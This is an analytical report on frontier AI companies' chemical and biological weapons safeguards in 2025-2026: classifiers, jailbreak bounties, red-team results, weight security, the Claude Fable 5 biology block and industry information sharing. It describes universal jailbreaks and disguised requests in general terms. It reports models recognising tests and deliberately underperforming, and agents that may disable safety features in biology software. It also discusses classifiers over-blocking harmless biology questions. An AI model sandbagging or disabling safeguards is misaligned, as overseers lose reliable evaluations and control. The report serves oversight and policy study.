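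The best evidence that classifiers achieve this comes from a public challenge to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Their answers tended to be less detailed than an unprotected model's, although many people moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

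But Anthropic protected the released Opus 4 with different, smaller classifiers. It aimed to block fewer legitimate questions, and it warns that these classifiers may be easier to beat. It also says its protection is weaker against an attacker who needs only a little advice. The safeguards would do little against a novice who got a good plan in one afternoon and spent the next six months carrying it out alone.

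The next layer checks stored conversations. A company can use slower, more powerful checks at this stage because no user is waiting for an answer. They come too late to block anything, but they can reveal a new jailbreak or a user who keeps returning to the same subject. Google's system automatically flags suspicious use for human reviewers, some of whom are CBRN specialists.

If the reviewers confirm serious misuse, OpenAI can close the account. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under other names, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from its own testers, and its staff banned every tester who had been active. This shows the process can catch people who attack the system hard for hours, but an attacker who spread questions over months would be harder to spot.

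Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. It said it could often fix a weakness within ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but deeper problems might take weeks or months.

Some legitimate researchers need the information that these layers block, for example to develop vaccines. Anthropic exempts organisations from some of the blocking after checking that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed Anthropic's rules in the past, and it continues to monitor them. OpenAI was still building its equivalent when it launched ChatGPT agent, and planned to give vetted users detailed answers on dual-use biology but not on weapons. Google's list of protections for Deep Think included no such scheme.

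These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and runs a copy without the safeguards. Anthropic says it used more than 100 security controls to prevent such theft. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives the company time to notice a theft. In a hypothetical case, copying out a one-terabyte model at a limit of one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not national intelligence services that target it specifically.

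Google added no new security measures for Deep Think. The company had already met the level of security that its framework required, the second of five on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

### The same reasoning in three companies

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Significant help for a low-resourced actor, making a mass-casualty event substantially easier |
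| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Status claimed | Not determined; ASL-3 as a precaution | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Alert threshold reached; Critical Capability Level undecided |
| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, later review, bounties, vetted exemptions, new security controls | Refusals, two-stage monitoring, bans, bounties, planned trusted access, security controls | Model and system interventions, rate limits, later review, bans, existing security level |
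| Outside testing | Deloitte on capability; paid jailbreakers on safeguards | SecureBio and Signature Science on capability; FAR.AI and the UK and US government institutes on safeguards | Seven outside experts and several unnamed groups on capability |

The companies' thresholds are similar, but OpenAI and Google require large-scale harm, while Anthropic's wording for CBRN-3 sets no minimum number of casualties. All three companies compare a model with a world in which today's chatbots don't exist. Otherwise, a company could say its product adds little risk because a rival's is already just as dangerous.

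OpenAI gave the fullest account of attempts to break its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to internal material that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. Google said it had tested its protections against jailbreaks, but it published no results.

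The tests mostly concerned biology, whatever the companies called them. Anthropic relied on the British and American government institutes for chemical tests and ran none of its own. OpenAI also used its biology results as an indicator for chemistry, because it considered biological threats more severe. Google left detailed questions about chemistry to its outside testers.

Each company applied safeguards to its model unless the evidence showed that the model was safe without them. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached its Critical Capability Level, much as Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Google went slightly further than the others by declaring that its model had reached a threshold, though only the alert threshold.

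The rule makes sense when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of the attacks that a model would otherwise make possible, and that an attack would do $500 billion of damage. The safeguards would be worth the money if the chance of such an attack without them were more than one in 5,000 each year. I made these numbers up because nobody knows the real ones. But no test from 2025 could have measured a probability that small, so developers waiting for proof would have delayed safeguards indefinitely.

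But a company would bear only a small part of that $500 billion, while it pays for all of its safeguards. The calculation explains why the public would want such precautions, but only partly explains why three competing companies took them.

The companies themselves also judged whether their safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's policy required it to make its models "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might think it required much more. An internal advisory group at OpenAI accepted the company's safeguards, and an internal council at Google reviewed the written case for Google's safeguards before launch. Outsiders found weaknesses for the companies to fix, but none had the power to stop a release.

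### Did OpenAI and Google copy Anthropic?

Anthropic claims that its rivals followed its lead, first with frameworks and then with classifiers, which could explain why the companies' safeguards are similar. The companies' models may instead have reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, so that each company found the same cause for concern in its own tests.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the frameworks than for the launches. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy, so it had plenty of time to study that policy. OpenAI's footnotes about Anthropic also suggest imitation. Google DeepMind (2025) credited "evolving best practices in frontier AI safety" when it revised its framework in September 2025, which suggests that it was learning from others in the industry, though it didn't name them.

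The launches came too close together for OpenAI and Google to have done much of the work by copying Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 56 days after Anthropic released Opus 4 in late May, and Google followed with Deep Think 15 days later. OpenAI says its safeguards built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks, and the British institute first tested an earlier version of them on o3. Google had an alert threshold in its framework before Anthropic acted, and says its protections for Deep Think followed principles from a paper its researchers published in April 2025.

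Anthropic's example may still have affected OpenAI's decision to rate the model High. OpenAI had released o3 in April without that rating, and SecureBio found the agent no better than o3 on many tasks. By July, however, Anthropic had shown that a developer could admit this kind of uncertainty and still sell its product, and legal duties for large models were about to begin in the European Union. On the other hand, the agent's ability to search and combine sources was new and relevant to misuse, and OpenAI may have needed until July to finish its safeguards. The published evidence isn't enough to separate these explanations.

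The classifiers are also mixed evidence of borrowing. Anthropic's researchers had described their method in a paper early in 2025, so rivals had time to borrow from it. OpenAI's taxonomy, like Anthropic's constitution, separates weapons work from risky dual-use biology and from harmless science. But OpenAI's two-stage design is different, and any company that wanted to block weapons advice without blocking biology lessons would need a similar division.

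Shared advisers probably account for part of the resemblance between the companies' safeguards. SecureBio helped both Anthropic and OpenAI work out what a likely attacker would look like, and Anthropic also drew on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that ask the same few specialists how an attack might unfold will tend to build similar defences, even if they never look at each other's.

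The frameworks look partly borrowed, while the timing in 2025 looks mostly like separate responses to similar models. Both explanations fit the idea that higher stakes change behaviour, because in each case a company accepted the drawbacks of safeguards before its product had hurt anyone. The distinction matters more for the future, because a company that responds to its own tests has a reason to keep its safeguards if a rival drops its own, while one that follows a leader may weaken its safeguards when the leader does.

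### Where the thresholds stand now

Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that already exist (CB-1) and for novel ones (CB-2). The uncertainty over Opus 4 in 2025 was about whether it could help people who have basic training. Anthropic considered the model far from the next level, at which it would substantially help experts develop novel threats. For Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the close decision was about CB-2, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed that threshold.

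OpenAI has kept its rating at "High" from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2, so the label now covers a very wide range of capability. It applies both to a product that may or may not have been able to help a novice and to models that outscore every expert who has taken the Virology Capabilities Test. The public would see a change in the rating only if OpenAI rated a model at the next level, "Critical".

Google published a far longer assessment for Gemini 4 Argon than it had for Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against both the Critical Capability Level and the lower Tracked Capability Level. It also describes a trusted-access programme, which Google had not offered with Deep Think. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary in Argon's model card "cannot rule out various thresholds".

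Google's CBRN assessment of Argon also covers whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, a problem that hardly figured in the decisions of 2025. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Anthropic could release Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections because it trusted the model's lower scores. A developer that can't rule out deliberate underperformance has less reason to trust a low score, and would have to keep the stronger safeguards on more of its models.

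## What happened to these safeguards when they became costly

Anthropic said its 2025 protections came at a reasonable cost, so keeping them did little to test its priorities. It faced a harder test in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and blocked it from answering most questions about biology and chemistry. Critics objected, and Anthropic loosened the block in August. Earlier that year, it had also weakened a promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI's and Google's policies let them relax their protections when a rival's are weaker.

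### What a classifier costs

Classifiers use computing power and turn away some harmless requests, and people who are turned away may take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers have measured the first two costs. In the early 2025 paper that introduced their method, they reported that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. The extra refusals are few, but the extra computing is expensive. It would add almost $24 million a year to the bill for a model that cost $100 million a year to run.

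A second version, which the researchers described in January 2026, used much less computing power. A light check runs on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier check, much as OpenAI's two-stage system does. This version refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Both sets of figures come from research systems. Claude Opus 4 launched with different, smaller classifiers, so its use of computing power and its refusal rate may have been higher or lower.

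These classifiers were easy to keep partly because they screened for a narrow set of questions about weapons, which hardly any customers ask. A company that cared only moderately about biological weapons might keep such a filter just to avoid a scandal.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biologists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it now also worried about well-resourced groups doing risky biological research. Its 2025 protections were aimed mainly at people with modest resources.

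Anthropic gave the example of a test in which it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the most capable ones beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, though that would take much more than predicting one trait of a harmless one. Anthropic also described shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this context.

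Anthropic therefore made the classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry. When they detected such a request, the company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, including interventions over cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. This average is a poor measure of how much the safeguards affected biologists, who could trigger them in nearly every session even if users in other fields, such as law, never did.

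An informal test by seconds0 shows how broad the block was. The test used 120 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style questions. Opus 4.8 answered them all, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but 57 per cent of the other 75, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology.

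seconds0 took the higher rate for school biology as a sign that the classifier was misfiring. A gap of four questions could easily be chance, though, and Anthropic later said that it had blocked almost all biology queries on purpose. The test is better evidence that Anthropic blocked a great deal of harmless material than that the classifier malfunctioned.

In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that if every new model had Fable 5's launch restrictions, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of biological competence. The biologist feared that such claims would lead to harsh regulation and slow the search for new treatments.

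The fear of regulation had some basis. The US government had just issued an export control directive against foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic had taken the model offline. Cremieux's guest author thought the company was partly responsible because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for government powers to block dangerous models. Anthropic later restored access. The dispute was mainly about the model's cybersecurity abilities, but it showed that a developer's warnings about its own product could harm its business far more than a classifier does.

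Anthropic kept giving such warnings. In August it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". A company worried mainly about sales would by then have had good reason to soften its wording.

Anthropic has not published how much business it lost with biologists. The loss was probably smaller than outright refusals would have caused, because users still got an answer from a strong model. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to use such a crude block. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all of biology let it start selling the model to programmers, banks and everyone else immediately.

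Anthropic declined to sell its best biological abilities to the public, whereas a company indifferent to the risk would have sold them. But it avoided the most expensive precaution, delaying the whole launch, and the precaution it chose most affected people who needed help with biology.

### Better targeting or weaker protection?

On 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that in its own tests the classifiers now diverted biology requests to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often. This figure covers all diverted biology requests, not only the harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the company corrected.

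Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The customers with the most to spend on biology therefore gained the least from the update, which suggests that their money didn't determine which questions Anthropic restricted.

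The update could still have weakened protection. Anthropic says its classifiers block plainly harmful requests, requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. In August it shrank the margin. The company also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A wide margin helps catch them because a disguised request may still fall inside it. A narrower margin gives equal protection only if the classifier has become better at detecting disguised requests.

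Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no figure for how often the classifier misses such content, before or after the change.

The 85 per cent figure can't make up for that. Suppose the old classifier diverted 100,000 biology requests in a week, 20 of them from people who wanted a weapon, and the new one diverts 15,000. If those still include all 20, Anthropic has spared its users a lot of trouble without reducing safety. If they include only five, 15 would-be attackers now get through. The fall is 85 per cent in either case, because dangerous requests are so rare that they barely affect the total. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless.

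Better evidence would come from running both versions of the classifier on the same hidden set of dangerous and harmless requests, and publishing how many of each they blocked. SecureBio's BioTIER test already measures both missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones. Outside testers could also report how long they needed to defeat each version. If that time stayed the same while the new version blocked fewer harmless requests, Anthropic could fairly claim that the new version was better targeted.

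On present evidence, better targeting is the more likely explanation for most of the change. Most of the requests that Anthropic unblocked were of a kind that Opus 4.8 had already been answering, and blocking school biology can't have done much to stop terrorists. It is not known whether Anthropic also gave up some protection against disguised requests.

### Exceptions for vetted customers

Anthropic intended from the start to exempt some scientists from the block. In June it planned a programme to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and it expected some of them to join within weeks. When it released the next version in September, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had set up an access programme with the US government for the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, but that enrolment for scientists would open "soon".

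Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals several Claude models with what the company describes as a refined set of safeguards that is more permissive for biology. This is more cautious than removing the safeguards altogether, as Anthropic had planned to do in June for its first small group.

Better classifiers can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker when both ask exactly the same question, so it is sensible for developers to vet people. But vetting replaces the risk that a classifier will be fooled with the risk that someone will steal an approved account or that an approved scientist will misuse one. Anthropic was slow to open vetted access to scientists, which is some evidence that its safeguards are durable, because each month of delay kept paying customers from using the model's best features.

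The company relaxed its data retention policy sooner. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic from its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to spot new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Firms that handle confidential information often want their suppliers to keep none of it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control. It planned to phase the system in from the autumn, and said that until then eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

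For those customers, Anthropic would presumably have no stored conversations to check for misuse. Most are probably established companies, where someone is unlikely to be building a weapon, so the added risk may be small. But this change is clearer evidence of a retreat than the August update, because Anthropic relaxed a requirement it had described as necessary for safety only three months earlier, before the replacement was ready.

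### How long the safeguards resist attack

A safeguard can also become less effective without any change of policy if attackers get better at defeating it. Evidence from outside testers suggests that the best biological safeguards have become harder to defeat, although none has proved unbeatable.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them had become much harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that British and American government testers' work on biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete changes in its systems.

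Several hours of expert work is still a small obstacle for a determined group, and once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. The protection therefore depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find compared with how long the developer takes to notice and fix it. Anthropic estimates that a fix can take days to months. If an attacker can find a jailbreak in a day and the company takes a week to fix it, the attacker can use it for about a week and has enough time to find another before the first stops working.

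The published results for Fable 5 look stronger, but they concern cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for a reward found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The British institute made progress towards one in a short first round. In discussing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. These results are encouraging because the biology classifiers use the same general approach, but can't show how those classifiers performed before or after August.

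Improvements at one company also do not spread to the rest of the industry, as GPT-5.6 Sol's weak refusal score on BioTIER showed. An attacker who would need days to defeat one company's safeguards might get answers to some requests from another company's model without a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

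Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. It couldn't tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, the top level of RAND's security scale is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND called reaching that level "currently not possible".

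The company also said it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with review by outside experts in certain circumstances. In February it said its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running trials of the process.

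Outsiders can learn more from these reports than from the old policy, since Anthropic has to describe the gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry. But a company can report a gap and still go ahead with a release, which the old promise was meant to prevent.

A critic could answer Anthropic that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company will be most tempted to take risks. A company with a long lead can pause with little risk to that lead, even without a promise. If Anthropic will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, the promise no longer covers the situation it was written for.

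Anthropic's defenders can answer that the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped alone while careless rivals kept going. That depends on whether a pause would lead others to stop too, or give governments a reason to act. Anthropic once hoped its thresholds would have this effect, and it now says they mostly didn't. But no developer had paused under such a policy, so Anthropic could judge only the effect of its announcements and precautions.

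Uncertainty also explains the change less well than the prospect of much higher costs does. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it applied the stronger protections anyway. Uncertainty makes it hard to persuade other companies, as Anthropic says, but it didn't stop Anthropic from acting alone when it could afford to.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections after dropping the pledge, and four months later it extended its biology classifiers to block far more than before. So its biological safeguards became stricter even though its promises became weaker. This fits a company that takes biological risk seriously but won't make commitments that could put it behind its competitors. Outsiders also have to rely more on Anthropic's judgement, because its published policy now rules out less.

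### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's unprotected release, but only on the conditions described earlier, which include giving public notice and staying more protective than that rival. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the release happened and share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still stronger.

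Fortune read the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. That reading is fair about the clause's scope but leaves out its conditions. OpenAI also says it will halt development of a model with Critical biological capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. As written, that is a stronger commitment to stop than Anthropic now makes.

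The framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. This part of the framework does not include the conditions on public notice and on staying ahead of the rival. If the group accepted somewhat weaker safeguards because similar models were already available, it might regard this as an ordinary judgement rather than an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

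Google's April 2026 framework makes rivals' conduct part of its normal assessment. Google says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It can consider this when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can accept weaker security for a model's weights if comparable models elsewhere have weaker security. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise in its framework to announce such a decision or to remain more protective than the rival.

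All three companies leave chatbots out of the comparison when they decide whether a model is dangerous, as their 2025 thresholds showed. But OpenAI and Google do consider rivals' models when they decide how much protection is enough. They can therefore classify a model as dangerous and still release it with weaker safeguards because a rival's model is also dangerous.

There is a good argument for these clauses. If an unprotected model with the same abilities is freely available, an attacker will use that one, so blocking vaccine researchers on a protected model does harm without preventing an attack. The argument holds only if attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards, can get it to work as well, and will still be able to use it next year. They may instead use the chatbot they already have.

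The argument also becomes dangerous if everyone uses it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models with good safeguards, and one drops its safeguards. Each of the others can say that relaxing its own would add little risk. If all four do relax them, each decision looks reasonable, but the public has lost four more sets of working safeguards. If the first company later restores its safeguards, it can point to the other four as a reason to relax them again. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would slow this process but wouldn't stop it, because a company can easily be slightly more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

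OpenAI may soon change its clause as part of a planned revision of the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that went beyond legal requirements. On 1 September, it used the existing thresholds to rate a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Posts in OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom between 7 October and 9 November include new rules for model behaviour and new protections for teenagers, but no new *Preparedness Framework*.

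## Information sharing and joint biosecurity action between rivals

An AI company can respond to a rival's weak safeguards by relaxing its own or by helping the rival improve. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that might work on other companies' models, it can warn OpenAI and Google before attackers try it on theirs. In March 2025, six competitors agreed to exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026, some of them lobbied together for checks on synthetic DNA, promised resources to a British biosecurity laboratory and began planning a standards body.

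### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement. It came 20 months after the Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to create a secure way of sharing information. In the meantime, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

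Members can share three kinds of information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. *Threats* are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may also tell each other who the attackers might be and how they operate. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities "that have the potential to cause large-scale harm to society", such as helping with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

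Competitors take a legal risk when they exchange such information. If they discuss which abilities to withhold from customers, or when a model will be safe enough to release, an antitrust regulator may suspect collusion. A full account of a jailbreak may also reveal how a company's classifier works, which is a trade secret. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It limited sharing to members and to major risks to national security and public safety.

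Some safety laws create another difficulty by requiring companies to report serious incidents to a government within a set time. The Frontier Model Forum warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger such duties in its slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company might hesitate to warn its rivals if the warning started a deadline for reporting to a regulator. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, so a government can't rely on it to learn what the companies tell each other.

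Read literally, the definition of vulnerabilities could cover some consumer failures. A trick that makes an image generator undress a real person is a jailbreak, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm has a flaw that compromises its safety. But the Forum's examples all involve someone attacking the model, and a chatbot can flatter its users without being attacked. Flattery would count as a capability of concern only if the companies added up its effects across millions of people. In mid-2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still described the same three categories and gave no consumer failure as an example.

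The companies could have written a broader agreement, so its narrow scope is some evidence that they take catastrophic risks more seriously than consumer failures. But they have less need for a confidential channel to learn about each other's consumer failures. They can usually read about a rival's sycophantic chatbot in the news, whereas publishing a jailbreak for weapons advice would help attackers.

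### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said that its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law, but did not explain how.

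The Forum had also used the agreement to produce material on dual-use prompts, including guidance on how models should answer and sets of examples for evaluating them. This could be more useful than another list of jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5's trouble with biologists showed how hard it is to block dangerous questions without also blocking legitimate ones, and a common set of examples would let companies compare which questions they block. The Forum hoped to say more about it later in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July, has no title on the subject.

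The update doesn't say how many warnings members exchanged, name a case, or show that a shared item changed a product. It says only that the information "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety and security. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many warnings members exchanged, how many of the jailbreaks worked on the recipient's model, and how long the fixes took, without helping an attacker much. OpenAI released similar figures in 2025 about the attacks on ChatGPT agent that British government testers had found. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the channel prevents attacks every week or only passes on a few outdated jailbreaks a year.

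Members pay little for the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had split the whole 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000. Sharing information may hurt them more commercially, since a company that reports a jailbreak admits a weakness and gives its competitors free research. That would be a real sacrifice if members promptly share their most valuable findings, but nobody outside the Forum knows whether they do.

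The Forum also planned to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, whose models an attacker could otherwise turn to.

### Common guidance on biology

The Forum's members and outside biosafety experts meet regularly to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. Of the 18 issue briefs on the Forum's list, five are about biology, and none has a title about companion chatbots, sycophancy or sexualised images. This partly reflects the Forum's purpose of managing significant risks to public safety and security, which its founders chose in 2023, before the 2025 launches.

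In a March 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum set out its members' preliminary thinking on how much companies should disclose about their biological tests. It proposed that companies publish some results, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest to themselves. Such a scheme can keep dangerous details out of circulation, but it can also give a company an excuse to withhold details that are merely embarrassing. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind a company had left out.

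The Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds on 12 May 2025, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It described an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Joint discussion therefore probably explains some of the similarity between the companies' thresholds that year. The brief came too late to have much effect on Opus 4, because Anthropic had been preparing its protections since at least February. The companies also already had their own frameworks, so the Forum may have been recording existing agreement.

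That agreement was weaker on safeguards. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* listed possible protections and marked how many members mentioned each one in their frameworks. Every member mentioned training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring prompts and answers. Only some mentioned releasing models in stages, watching for abuse over time, or using custom-trained classifiers, which Anthropic relied on heavily for Opus 4. The Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

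A company may use a safeguard that it leaves out of its framework, so the list isn't conclusive evidence of what each company did in practice. But it suggests that the six members had agreed on little more than the basic layers when OpenAI and Google launched their protected models. The Forum also declined to recommend a combination of safeguards, because researchers were still measuring how well each one resisted attack.

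In its taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum warned that a company's safeguards may eventually become obsolete if others train equally capable models without any. Society would then depend on measures outside the models, such as controls on laboratory supplies. The six companies were acknowledging that an attack could still happen even if all of them protected their own models well.

By July 2026 the concern had moved from chatbots that answer questions to AI agents that operate specialised biology software. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, agents could let untrained people use this software and help experts do work that was previously beyond them. The Forum cited RAND experiments suggesting that safety features built into the software are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. It also advised companies not to rely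 on monitoring designed for chatbots, because misuse of an agent may be apparent only across many separate steps.

The advice is cautious even though the risks it describes are severe. The Forum wrote that some developers "may be well-positioned" to test these combinations, but it set no threshold or date for doing so. Six competitors can more easily agree on a list of concerns than on a rule that might delay one of their launches.

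The companies have spent more on research than on the Forum's own operations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors, and its grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Cooperation to protect revenue

The companies also cooperate when mostly money is at stake, so the high stakes of biological risk may not fully explain why they share information about it.

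In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor puts large numbers of questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. According to an anonymous source, US officials had estimated that unauthorised copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

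The companies also have a legitimate safety concern, because a copied model may lack the original's protections against weapons advice. But a cheaper copy can also take their customers. The case suggests that a threat to revenue can be enough to make these rivals cooperate, so the existence of a sharing channel is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe changed their behaviour.

The timing gives some support to the companies' account. The Forum announced its agreement two months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed the American industry with its R1 model in January 2025. But the Forum had already been working on the agreement for about a year, so R1 can't have been the original reason for it.

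Shared losses may explain rivals' cooperation on model copying and biosecurity better than safety or revenue alone. Copying threatens every leading American developer, and an attack planned with one company's chatbot could bring regulation for all of them. A consumer scandal usually hurts one company most and may even send customers to its competitors, so they have less to gain from preventing it, however much they care about users.

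People familiar with the effort also told Hindustan Times that the companies were sharing only limited information about copying because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Sharing information to protect profits is probably harder to defend before a regulator than sharing a warning about a weapons jailbreak, so safety work may have an advantage in this channel.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

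The most widely supported joint step of 2026 concerned a different industry, the manufacture of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order this DNA from specialised manufacturers, and scientists have long known that viruses can be reconstructed from it. Many manufacturers voluntarily check whether a requested sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. No US law requires all of them to screen orders in this way.

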